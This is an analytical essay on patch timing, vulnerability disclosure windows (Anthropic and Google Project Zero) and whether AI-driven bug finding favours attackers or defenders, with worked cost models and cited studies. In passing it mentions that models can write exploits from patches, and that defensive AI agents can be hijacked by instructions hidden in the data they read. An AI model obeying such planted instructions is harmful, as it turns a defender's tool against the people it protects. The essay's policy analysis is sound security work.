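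A waiting period also delays security patches, because they are usually new releases. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, therefore applies its waiting period only to ordinary updates. It identifies security updates from published advisories, so an attacker can't skip the wait by calling a release an urgent security fix. A genuine patch released without an advisory still has to wait.

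### When is waiting worth it?

A simple calculation can show how these risks compare. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a company runs a public web server, and on each day without the patch there is a 0.1% chance of a break-in that would cost $2 million. If the company installs the patch immediately, there is a 2% chance that the update is bad and causes an outage costing $200,000. A day of testing lowers that chance to 0.8%, and seven days lower it to 0.5%. The expected loss is roughly

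(days waited × daily chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in) + (chance of a bad update × cost of an outage)

For a seven-day wait, this comes to 7 × 0.001 × $2,000,000 + 0.005 × $200,000, or $15,000. The table compares this server with an isolated one, where a break-in is a hundred times less likely, and with a public server that runs a factory, where an outage would cost $5 million.

| Wait before installing | Public web server | Isolated server | Factory server |
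|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| One day | $3,600 | $1,620 | $42,000 |
| Seven days | $15,000 | $1,140 | $39,000 |

For the public web server, one day of testing is slightly better than none, and a week is much worse than either. The first day removes most of the risk of a bad update, so testing for six more days leaves the server exposed for little benefit. If the daily chance of a break-in rises above 0.12%, the company should skip the one-day test. A week of testing is better than one day only if the daily chance is below 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

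The choice also depends on how easily the company can undo a bad update. If it can restore the old version within minutes, so that an outage costs $20,000 instead of $200,000, installing the patch immediately has an expected loss of $400, compared with $2,160 for waiting a day. Good backups and a tested way to reverse updates may therefore help a company patch quickly as much as a stricter deadline would. They help less against a malicious update, which may let an attacker in before anyone reverses it.

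The calculation treats every unpatched day as equally dangerous, but the early days are probably the most dangerous, especially now that attackers can use AI to develop attacks from patches. Security blogger jcmunera reports Verizon's finding that the chance of seeing a known exploited vulnerability attacked again falls by roughly half at 30 days. A company that plans to wait should therefore have a reason for each early day it waits.

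Organisations rarely know these probabilities, and the PHP emergency shows that they are hard to check afterwards. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, wrote that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". Fast patching presumably helped, but website owners and hosting companies had also used other defences, and many of the attackers' exploits didn't work.

### Systems that can't be patched quickly

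Some organisations have little choice about speed. Installing a patch on an industrial control system may mean stopping a water plant or a production line. A medical device maker has to check that a patched device still treats patients safely, which can be a good reason to take longer. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, described water and electricity companies as struggling to patch in time (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic warns of growing cyber threat*). He thought it might take about a year and a half for stability to return.

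Clinton advised organisations to block outside access to their most sensitive networks. An attacker who can't reach an unpatched machine can't exploit it. Under CISA's directive, an agency can get more time to patch a machine if it removes the machine from the public internet. Complete isolation is hard, though. Technicians may need to connect to a pump remotely, and a hospital scanner has to send its images to other computers. An attacker who breaks into a connected computer may then be able to reach the pump or scanner.

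A filter in front of a machine can help when the machine has to stay reachable. Cloudflare, which passes traffic to many websites, began blocking requests that tried to exploit the PHP vulnerabilities at 3:02 am UTC on 21 October (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). Websites behind the filter got some protection without their owners changing anything, but an attacker may find a form of the request that the filter doesn't recognise. Some governments took their websites offline, which stopped attacks through those sites but made an outage certain rather than possible.

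Xiao and colleagues prefer measures that reduce the number of usable vulnerabilities. Exploit mitigations are built-in checks that make it harder for an attacker to use a bug to take control of a machine. One of these, the shadow stack, keeps a protected second copy of the addresses a program should return to after finishing each task. If an attacker overwrites the first copy, the two no longer match and the program stops. The attacker can still crash the program, but a crash is usually much less harmful than a takeover.

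Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, which accounted for roughly a third of the vulnerabilities in Charrier and colleagues' count for 2025. They do little to prevent logic errors, and rewriting an old program in one can take years and introduce new mistakes. A medical device that its manufacturer no longer updates is unlikely to get such a rewrite.

Removing unneeded software is less ambitious and often quicker. A server without PHP had nothing to patch in October and faced no risk from a bad update. But owners can only remove PHP if they know it is there, which requires the same inventory that many organisations were still putting together on the day of the emergency. CISA's directive requires agencies to have such an inventory (CISA, 2026). They must identify and label every machine they manage, and confirm each quarter which of their addresses are open to the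 internet.

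## Should vulnerabilities be made public sooner than 90 days after they are reported?

In February 2026 Anthropic doubted that the 90-day disclosure window would hold, but it didn't say whether the window should become shorter or longer. On 16 November it chose shorter windows for reports sent from 1 January 2027, with 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for all others. Three days earlier, Google's Project Zero had announced its own move towards 30 days.

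### The new policies

Anthropic changed two other periods. If a maintainer doesn't answer the first report, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities already under attack is unchanged.

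Project Zero chose a simpler rule, called "Full X". It publishes a vulnerability's details X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. According to Silvanovich, X is 90 for now and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team no longer allows an extra 14 days when a patch is nearly ready, or 30 days for users to install it.

| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 |
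|---|---|---|
| Not patched in time | Public on day 30 if high or critical, otherwise day 45 | Public on day 90, later day 60 and then day 30 |
| Patched in time | Full details about 30 days after the patch | Public on the same day as if there were no patch |
| Already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Extra time | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress | Only in rare exceptions |

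At the current setting of Project Zero's rule, details of a vulnerability sometimes come out later than they did under the previous rule. In Project Zero's example, a vendor patches a vulnerability on day 47. The details would once have come out on day 77, but now they come out on day 90. Details come out later than before if the patch arrives before day 60, and sooner if it arrives between day 60 and day 90. The 30-day setting will remove these delays.

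The team has tried a fixed date before. In 2020 it published reports after 90 days even if the vendor had patched early, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. It hoped vendors would write more thorough patches and more users would install them.

### The same vulnerability under both policies

Suppose someone reports a high-severity vulnerability on day 0, and both policies are at their 30-day setting. The table shows what becomes public if the vendor releases a patch on day 20 or never releases one.

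| Day | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A public ledger lists a report and its severity, but not the project | Nothing is public |
| About 7 | No change | The vendor, product and report date become public |
| 20, if patched | Users can install the patch and attackers can study it | The same |
| 30, if patched | No change | Full details become public |
| 30, if never patched | Details become public (day 44 with an extension) | Full details become public |
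| 50, if patched | Full details become public | No change |

An organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch, the median in Verizon's data, finishes on day 63. By then attackers have had the full details for 33 days under Project Zero's policy and 13 days under Anthropic's. They have had the patch for 43 days under both.

The difference therefore matters only if a full description helps someone who already has the patch. A description would have helped Claude Mythos Preview only a little, since that model could usually write a proof of concept from a Firefox patch, while Claude Opus 4.5 seldom could. Withholding the details for 30 days after a patch probably slows attackers with weaker tools more than those with the best ones.

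If the vendor never releases a patch, attackers have to find the vulnerability themselves unless it is published on day 30. Once it is published, attackers can read about it, but so can users, who may be able to switch off the affected feature or block access to it. Users who miss the announcement are worse off than before.

Project Zero's early notice carries a smaller risk. In a July 2025 Hacker News discussion, a user called woodruffw pointed out that a small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could relate to security. Anyone who knows that a fix is coming can probably pick it out at once. Project Zero thinks attackers learn very little from such notices, and gives the example of a vulnerability somewhere in Android's media server. This argument is convincing for a product as large as Android but less so for a small library.

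Anthropic's ledger avoids the problem by listing a hash, a short string computed from the text of the finding. Outsiders can't work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, they can check that they match the hash.

### Why secrecy is worth less

Both organisations give rediscovery as a main reason for the change. Silvanovich writes that a vulnerability reported now poses a much higher immediate risk to users than one reported a year ago. Anthropic says it could once expect a vulnerability to stay private for months but no longer can.

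Many open-source maintainers had reached the same view by the spring. Stanley handles vulnerability reports for OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on a public security mailing list, he wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find anything a language model had found. He wondered whether there was still any point in an embargo, the period when everyone who knows about a vulnerability keeps quiet. Bachmeyer went further and argued that projects should treat such vulnerabilities as already public.

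Greg KH replied that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel vulnerabilities within the few days it took to merge a patch. Tarreau had already started leaving unnecessary details out of the public description of a change and releasing the patch straight away, because "Embargoes now play against security". He also didn't think attackers needed the best model, since a determined person could run a small one several times. In May, Coopersmith, who works at Oracle, added that the kernel project and the developers of several DNS servers (the programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree.

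In one case that spring, a 30-day disclosure window would have been as useless as a 90-day one. Hyunwoo Kim privately reported a Linux vulnerability related to Copy Fail, and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported it nine hours later. Somebody else then worked out what the fix in the public code was for and posted about it, which ended the embargo.

Rediscovery is a good reason to shorten the window, but it doesn't explain why Project Zero dropped the 30 days for installation. Silvanovich's reason is how quickly attackers can now work from a patch. She treats a delay of zero as a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption, and worries that holding back the details gives people a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero says defenders seldom have the resources to study a patch as closely as attackers do, and that they use its reports to test fixes and improve their defences.

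Project Zero adopted a fixed disclosure date because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Before, it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to settle whether a single bug was fixed, and then whether the grace period applied. It still plans to track fixes, but they no longer change the date. This makes the work manageable for Project Zero and predictable for vendors, though a fixed 90-day deadline would do that just as well as a 30-day one.

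Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether severity should change the deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm an attack does, not how likely attackers are to find the vulnerability, so Project Zero has one window for everything it reports. Anthropic allows 15 more days for less serious findings, which lets a busy maintainer fix the worst ones first. Curl does the reverse and takes its less serious reports in public from the first day. If a maintainer disagrees with Anthropic about severity, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a finding medium instead of high gets 45 days.

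### What about volunteers?

Holt, who maintains MidnightBSD, a small free operating system, objected to Stanley's suggestion the next day. He wrote that somebody else might be able to find the same vulnerability with a language model, but that didn't mean anybody was looking. Many people would probably scan large projects, but they might not scan small ones. He has a day job, and a release takes him a few hours on top of writing and testing the patch. He didn't expect 90 days, "but a few would be nice", and he wanted anyone who made a vulnerability public to supply a possible patch.

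Stanley agreed with him and explained he had been thinking of large projects. His own already kept vulnerabilities private for 90 days at most, but they were struggling to manage so many reports in private, and more were leaking by accident.

Holt's point is a good argument against giving every project the same window. Rediscovery is most likely in popular software, which more often has people to write patches, so a short window is easiest to justify for projects that can meet it. A hobby project may face less risk of rediscovery and need more time. It is harder to choose a window for curl, which is popular but short of people.

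This matters more for Anthropic than for Project Zero, because Anthropic reports to hundreds of open-source projects. Anthropic promises to pace its reports and to include a patch or a temporary protection where it can, and eligible maintainers can apply for six months of free access to Claude. But its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows the 14-day extension only to maintainers who are engaged and making progress, so a volunteer who is on holiday or never saw the report doesn't qualify.

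The new deadlines also don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, noted that Anthropic hadn't said which deadline applied to them. This exception could be large, because by early November nearly two thirds of Anthropic's reports had gone out without outside review, though its own staff may have checked some of them.

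ROI AI, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities and reports them, called it "absurd" to make such reports public. It argued that publication puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers, while keeping reports private lets maintainers set their own timetable. That is true as long as nobody else finds the vulnerability, but Tarreau and the kernel developers had stopped believing that nobody else would.

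### Publishing vulnerabilities that have no patch

A shorter window will probably mean that more vulnerabilities become public before there is a patch, at least at first. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors patched 1,629 of the 1,927 vulnerabilities in Project Zero's record within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. If there had been no grace period and vendors had worked at the same speed, it would have published 298 without a patch, or about 15%. Some vendors would presumably have worked faster if they had known there was no extra time, but they would still have missed a 30-day deadline more often than a 90-day one.

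Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unpatched vulnerabilities made little difference to attackers. Its reports usually covered only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another vulnerability. A patch also tended to arrive soon after the deadline. This argument assumed that exploits were hard to write and that few vulnerabilities went unpatched. Models can now write many exploits cheaply, which is one of Silvanovich's reasons for changing the policy, and there are many more reports.

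Her November post is more cautious. Vendors had warned Project Zero that cutting the window immediately would expose unpatched vulnerabilities to attackers while the vendors were still improving their processes. She accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, so the 30-day window doesn't start until 2028. That gives the vendors that receive Project Zero's reports, many of them large companies, almost 14 months' notice, while the maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports, many of them volunteers, get less than seven weeks.

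A shorter window would make users safer overall only if enough vendors patched sooner because of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with a 90-day window every vendor patches on day 80. With a 30-day window, most patch on day 30, but the rest still take until day 80, which leaves their users exposed for 50 days after the full details are published. Each vendor that speeds up spares its users 50 days of exposure to a vulnerability that is still secret. If publication makes an attack ten times as likely on any given day, each vendor that doesn't speed up adds nine times as much risk as a faster one removes. More than 90% of vendors would then have to meet the deadline for users to be safer overall.

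Publication makes less difference if attackers are already quite likely to exploit a vulnerability while it is secret. If publication only triples the daily risk, for example, a 30-day window makes users safer when more than two thirds of vendors patch in time. Rediscovery by attackers therefore strengthens the case for 30 days, but the case still depends on most vendors meeting that deadline.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

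Project Zero has watched vendors respond to its deadlines for more than a decade. It reports that one vendor's response to bugs in the same product became 40% faster over seven years, and that another vendor began releasing security updates twice as often. About 13% of the patches between February 2015 and July 2025 arrived during the grace period, which suggests that vendors were working towards the deadline.

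This is reasonable evidence that deadlines help, but it isn't a controlled comparison. The vendors may have improved for other reasons over seven years, and Project Zero chose which two to mention. The evidence also doesn't show that 30 days would work better than 90. Vendors told Project Zero that some of them might give up on a deadline they couldn't meet. They also warned that bugs with a tight deadline could be fixed ahead of more severe ones.

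Project Zero had answered the second objection years earlier by encouraging other researchers to set deadlines too, so that vendors would again have to rank bugs by impact. Anthropic's change will give more reports a short deadline. But if a vendor can't meet most of its deadlines, it will still have to choose which ones to meet, and it may favor the finder whose publicity it fears most.

### Flaws that nobody can patch in a month

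Some fixes take longer than 30 days however hard people work. If the mistake is in an internet protocol's specification, everyone who makes compatible software has to agree on a change before they can release it. For these flaws, and for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, Anthropic will agree on a timeline with the vendor.

Project Zero is stricter, making exceptions only when publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay could help prevent. It has done so on five occasions in 12 years. Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in computer processors, stayed private for 216 days, and several flaws in the Exynos modems used in phones stayed private for 136 to 174 days. Silvanovich says there will be more exceptions, but she wants hardware makers to plan for a sudden disclosure because attackers may find a flaw first.

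A month earlier, Silvanovich (2026) described ways to protect users before a full patch is ready in *How to fix a bug in a fix*. She found that in emergencies vendors usually diagnose the problem and write the patch quickly, and that most of the delay comes from testing and delivery. A vendor can avoid some of this delay with a feature flag, a switch in the program that it can change from its own server. The vendor can test both settings long before an emergency, and changing the flag requires sending users very little data. In 2019 Apple used one to turn off group calls in FaceTime after people discovered a flaw that let callers eavesdrop.

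Users lose a feature when a vendor switches it off, but the vendor can sometimes avoid that by including a substitute. Meta built two versions of its video-calling library into the same program so that it could quickly return to the old one if the new one failed. Silvanovich suggests using two different libraries in the same way, so that a vulnerability in one doesn't force the vendor to disable calls.

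These methods work well for a large company whose products are always connected to its servers. They help less with open-source libraries, whose maintainers usually can't control the copies other people have installed, or with machines kept off the internet. Silvanovich also presents them as a way to deal with small numbers of urgent vulnerabilities, and a team with hundreds of open reports can't switch off hundreds of features.

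### Anthropic's overdue reports

Anthropic had trouble keeping to its old 90-day deadline. In June, VulnCheck's Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the deadline unpublished and another 168 would do so within a month. Anthropic had added no fixed vulnerabilities to the ledger since launching it almost three weeks earlier. Garrity considered the ledger a meaningful first step and said the next 30 days would test whether Anthropic meant to follow its policy.

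He also thought the policy contradicted itself. In one sentence, Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first". In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a vulnerability was patched on day 20, Anthropic would share details on day 20 under the first sentence and on day 65 under the second. Anthropic may have meant that it would publish a short notice first and the full details later, but this isn't explained in the policy. The 2027 version changes the numbers but keeps both sentences, so the two dates for the same vulnerability are now day 20 and day 50.

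Anthropic has corrected some of what Garrity criticised. Its ledger now includes the only Mythos Preview finding that had a CVE number in the Glasswing announcement, which he had complained was missing. But in November some high- and critical-severity reports were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline. Anthropic didn't say how many, but promised to publish them on its dashboard after giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz observed that the deadline that had already passed was three times as long as the new one.

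Publishing a vulnerability while an overloaded volunteer is still working on the patch can hurt users, which was a reason to wait. But a deadline puts pressure on maintainers only if they expect the finder to keep to it. Vendors know that Project Zero will, because it had published 95 unpatched vulnerabilities by July 2025. The extra 30 days for Anthropic's overdue reports run out in mid-December 2026.

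## Does AI favour attackers or defenders over time?

A head start in software security is temporary, although Logan Graham of Anthropic described the field as a race, which suggests that whoever moves first will win. Since August, attackers have been able to download a model roughly as good as the one Anthropic restricted in April. The outcome now depends on how much each side can achieve with similar tools.

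Researchers call this the offence-defence balance. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) defines it as the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure is a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to get past $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. The paper's main point is that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. Against $2 million of defences, the same attacker may need much more than $6 million, or much less.

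### What would count as evidence?

Attackers and defenders both benefit from finding vulnerabilities, so the number AI finds doesn't show which side it favours. Better evidence that AI favours defenders would be that attackers had to spend more on each break-in, or that repeated searches of the same program with the same effort found fewer and fewer vulnerabilities. More victims for the same spending would be evidence that it favours attackers. Outsiders can rarely see what attackers spend, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in the number of recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection.

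The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues that the balance between attack and defence makes sense only for specific operations between specific adversaries. A browser maker facing a spy agency and a dentist facing a criminal gang may see opposite effects from the same model. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University doubts that it is useful to work out which side is ahead, since the aim is to shift the balance towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for policymakers, but the question still matters for judging Anthropic's prediction that defenders will come out ahead, which could be wrong.

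### Why defenders might gain

Defenders can search their own code for bugs before release, when no users are exposed and attackers have no public patch to study. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of SQLite, a widely used database program. Google's AI found a bug in it that human reviewers had missed, and developers fixed the bug before it reached users.

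A patch also works against every attacker at once. If twenty groups have found the same vulnerability, one patch stops all twenty from exploiting it on any machine where the patch is installed.

Defenders also control the network where an attack takes place. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that they can slow an intruder by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how fast data can leave. AI also can't speed up some parts of an attack, such as moving stolen files, which can go only as fast as the network allows.

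### Why attackers might gain

An attacker needs only one way in. If a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and its developers patch 950, an attacker with a 2% chance of finding any particular vulnerability still has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the remaining 50. The security researcher Ross Anderson made this argument in general form and concluded that large numbers of hard-to-find vulnerabilities favour the attacker.

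Attackers also have no duty to test their work. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails nine times out of ten can try again, but a hospital can't accept a patch that fails one time in ten. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

Attackers can also add vulnerabilities by hiding them in supposed bug fixes and hoping that overworked maintainers accept them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research estimating that this attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it. Automated defences caught around 62% of the attempts.

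One opening isn't always enough, though. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a break-in as an "OR-of-ANDs". Any one path will do, but every step along that path has to work. Lohn calculates how much this helps defenders. If each of n layers of defence fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through all of them is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

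With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. Defenders could keep the chance that low against five million attempts with 27 such layers, or with ten layers that each fail about 11% of the time. A million times as many attempts therefore requires fewer than three times as many layers.

This works only if the layers fail independently. A stolen administrator password may open several at once, and a website exposed to the internet may have few layers. Lohn also models attackers who learn from their failures. With fifteen defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through stays below 5%. Lohn assumes that defenders repair every broken defence whenever they catch an attacker, which a company with no security staff won't manage.

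### Anthropic's prediction

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that this "gives defenders the advantage". A defender can patch a vulnerability without knowing how to exploit it, but an attacker needs a working exploit. The team estimated that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, and urged developers to use "this window" because the gap in the model's abilities was unlikely to last.

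That explained the window much more clearly than Anthropic had in February, but it soon closed. A month later, the company announced Mythos Preview, which could write exploits that Opus 4.6 almost never managed.

In April, Carlini and colleagues were optimistic about the long run but warned that the transition might be "tumultuous". They expected the advantage to go to whichever side got the most out of language models, and thought defenders would eventually direct their resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code shipped.

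Carlini and colleagues' main precedent was fuzzing, which people had also feared would help attackers. But a fuzzer only produces crashes, and someone with rare skills then has to turn a crash into an exploit. Mythos Preview can do both, which weakens the comparison. Carlini and colleagues also set no date for the end of the transition, so any year that favours attackers can be counted as part of it. The nearest thing to a date is a suggestion of a year and a half from Jason Clinton, an Anthropic security officer.

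According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, AI may restore the balance in the long run, but defenders are losing out for now. Defensive AI agents can also be attacked themselves, the paper adds, for instance through instructions hidden in the data they read. Murphy and Stone agree that defenders could eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders, but doubt that most companies will invest enough to benefit soon.

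### Can vulnerabilities run out?

Anthropic's long-run prediction is easier to believe if software contains few enough vulnerabilities for defenders to find most of them. Schneier on Security's *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014) explains that when vulnerabilities are sparse, each patch removes a significant share of what attackers could use, but when they are plentiful, attackers and defenders mostly find different ones, so patching does little to stop the next attack. Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. Nobody reported the Heartbleed vulnerability for two years, and then two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

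In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla tested whether the supply of vulnerabilities in software was running out. He took 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government index and measured the age of each from the release of the earliest version it affected. If the supply was running out, discoveries should have become rarer as the software aged. He found no clear decline in any of the four operating systems he examined. When he grouped the vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

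Even on assumptions that favoured depletion of the supply of vulnerabilities, half would remain unfound after roughly two and a half to three and a half years. Rescorla concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort of finding and publishing vulnerabilities. If the supply barely shrinks, an attacker is unlikely to find the same vulnerability that a researcher has just found, but publishing it exposes everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

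But he couldn't measure how hard people were searching. A steady number of discoveries could mean that the supply of vulnerabilities was constant, or that more people were searching a shrinking supply. In reply, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) presented evidence that vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, were running out. With more data, Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found that the decline had started later and was slower than Ozment first thought.

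Two decades later, Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, along with several dozen other problems. The supply of vulnerabilities had seemed to be shrinking only because people were running out of those they could find with the methods of the time. A better tool can make vulnerabilities plentiful again, even in a program that people have searched thoroughly.

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how much software there is. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argued that researchers can secure a particular program, such as Chrome, but that the world has an enormous amount of code, which keeps changing. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, offered a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines, which would mean 10,000 in a product with 30 million lines.

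*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find. Even without finding them all, defenders would gain a great deal if the next one cost more to find than most attackers could earn from it. That would be a big change from 2017, when Geer and Callas quoted the RAND Corporation in *To Burn or Not to Burn* as saying that a serious attacker could always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

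### More searching can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows how the same technology could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. If the defender patches everything it finds, the attacker can expect to be left with

A × (1 − D/N)

The table uses N = 100 and assumes that both sides find the same number of vulnerabilities. The last column changes the model by assuming that defenders patch only 12% of the vulnerabilities they find, which is about the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had a known patch in November.

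| Found by each side | Left for the attacker if defenders patch everything they find | Left if they patch 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

When each side finds few of the vulnerabilities, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half the vulnerabilities, the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, and more searching by both helps the defender. But if patching doesn't keep up, better search tools help the attacker in every row of the table.

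The model leaves out new vulnerabilities and assumes that attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that overlap between the two sides' discoveries would favour defenders, and the 25% to 60% overlap between Google's AI system and its fuzzer suggests that automated tools find many of the same mistakes. Garfinkel and Dafoe also thought that defenders would have a decisive advantage if tools let them find most of the vulnerabilities in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

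### Why new code matters

New vulnerabilities can be added with a simple equation:

vulnerabilities next year = vulnerabilities now + introduced − patched

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and each year its developers patch 30% of those present at the start of the year. In one case they introduce 100 new ones a year. In the other they introduce 400, because AI helps them write much more code.

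| Year | 100 introduced a year | 400 introduced a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 660 | 1,170 |
| 3 | 562 | 1,219 |
| 5 | 445 | 1,277 |
| Eventually | 333 | 1,333 |

The second program gets worse even though, from the second year on, its developers patch more vulnerabilities a year than the first program's do. Faster patching alone can't bring it down to the first program's level. Even if the developers patched every vulnerability present at the start of each year, the 400 new ones would remain at the end. Searching new code before release would work better. If that caught three quarters of the new vulnerabilities, the second program would have as many each year as the first.

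It is unclear which case is closer to reality. Murphy and Stone expect AI review to reduce bugs per line, but take no position on whether the total will fall. If AI halves the bugs per line while developers write three times as much code, they introduce 50% more bugs. Changes to old code can also create vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview found a mistake from 2003 in the video library FFmpeg that became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010.

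Installed systems improve later than current code. In year 3 of the better case, a user whose software is a year out of date still has the 660 vulnerabilities of year 2. Developers have since patched 198 of them, and attackers can study those patches. If developers had patched 60% that year instead of 30%, attackers would have 396 patches to study.

### Models from 2026

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a queue of vulnerabilities that defenders have found but not yet fixed. The queue keeps growing if findings arrive faster than people can handle them, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the serious ones. In simulations of 260 connected systems, faster discovery led to more break-ins. That result partly follows from the model's assumption that only vulnerabilities in the queue create a risk of attack, whereas a real attacker might find one before defenders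 do.

Faghani also writes that when a network depends on a few central machines, dividing it into separate parts can limit the spread of an attack better than faster patching. But in the paper's main comparison for such a network, the risk score was lower with patching capacity doubled (0.66) than with the network divided (0.83). With both, it was 0.62.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses data on more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. It assumes that AI speeds up the arrival, exploitation and patching of vulnerabilities by the same factor. If everything happens twice as fast and attackers exploit the same share of vulnerabilities, the number of successful exploits per year doubles. The paper finds that the number can grow by even more than the speedup, so a technology that helps both sides equally can still leave users worse off.

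*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the number of attackers interested in a vulnerability as growing while it stays unpatched. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if this growth is slower than both discovery and patching, so defenders can't make up for slow patching just by finding more vulnerabilities.

These mathematical models can't measure how fast attackers' activity is really growing. Like the simpler calculations, they suggest that better vulnerability discovery doesn't help defenders much unless patching keeps up.

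### What happened at firms with early access?

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the most direct measurement so far. It compares large American firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they fixed reported ones as quickly as before. The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

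That fall is less good for defenders than it sounds, because Mosk found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities hadn't changed. If a firm used to disclose 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploited 14, the share was 1.4%. If it now discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops below 0.6% even though no attacks were prevented. The result is still mildly good news, because publishing so many more vulnerabilities could have led to more attacks and apparently didn't.

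Other firms may have benefited too. After the launch, outside researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Mosk acknowledges that he can't see how many vulnerabilities remain or whether users installed the patches. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules.

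Contests between AI agents offer more controlled evidence. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this "an equilibrium", but 23 contests may be too few to detect a real difference.

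### Is well-tested software running out of vulnerabilities?

Firefox showed no sign of running out of vulnerabilities to find in the spring. Opus 4.6 found 22 early in the year, and Mythos Preview later found 271. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that 180 of the 271 were high-severity and that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. The weaker model had evidently missed a lot. To learn how much Mythos Preview missed, Mozilla could rerun it on the patched code with the same budget, then repeat the search with a stronger model.

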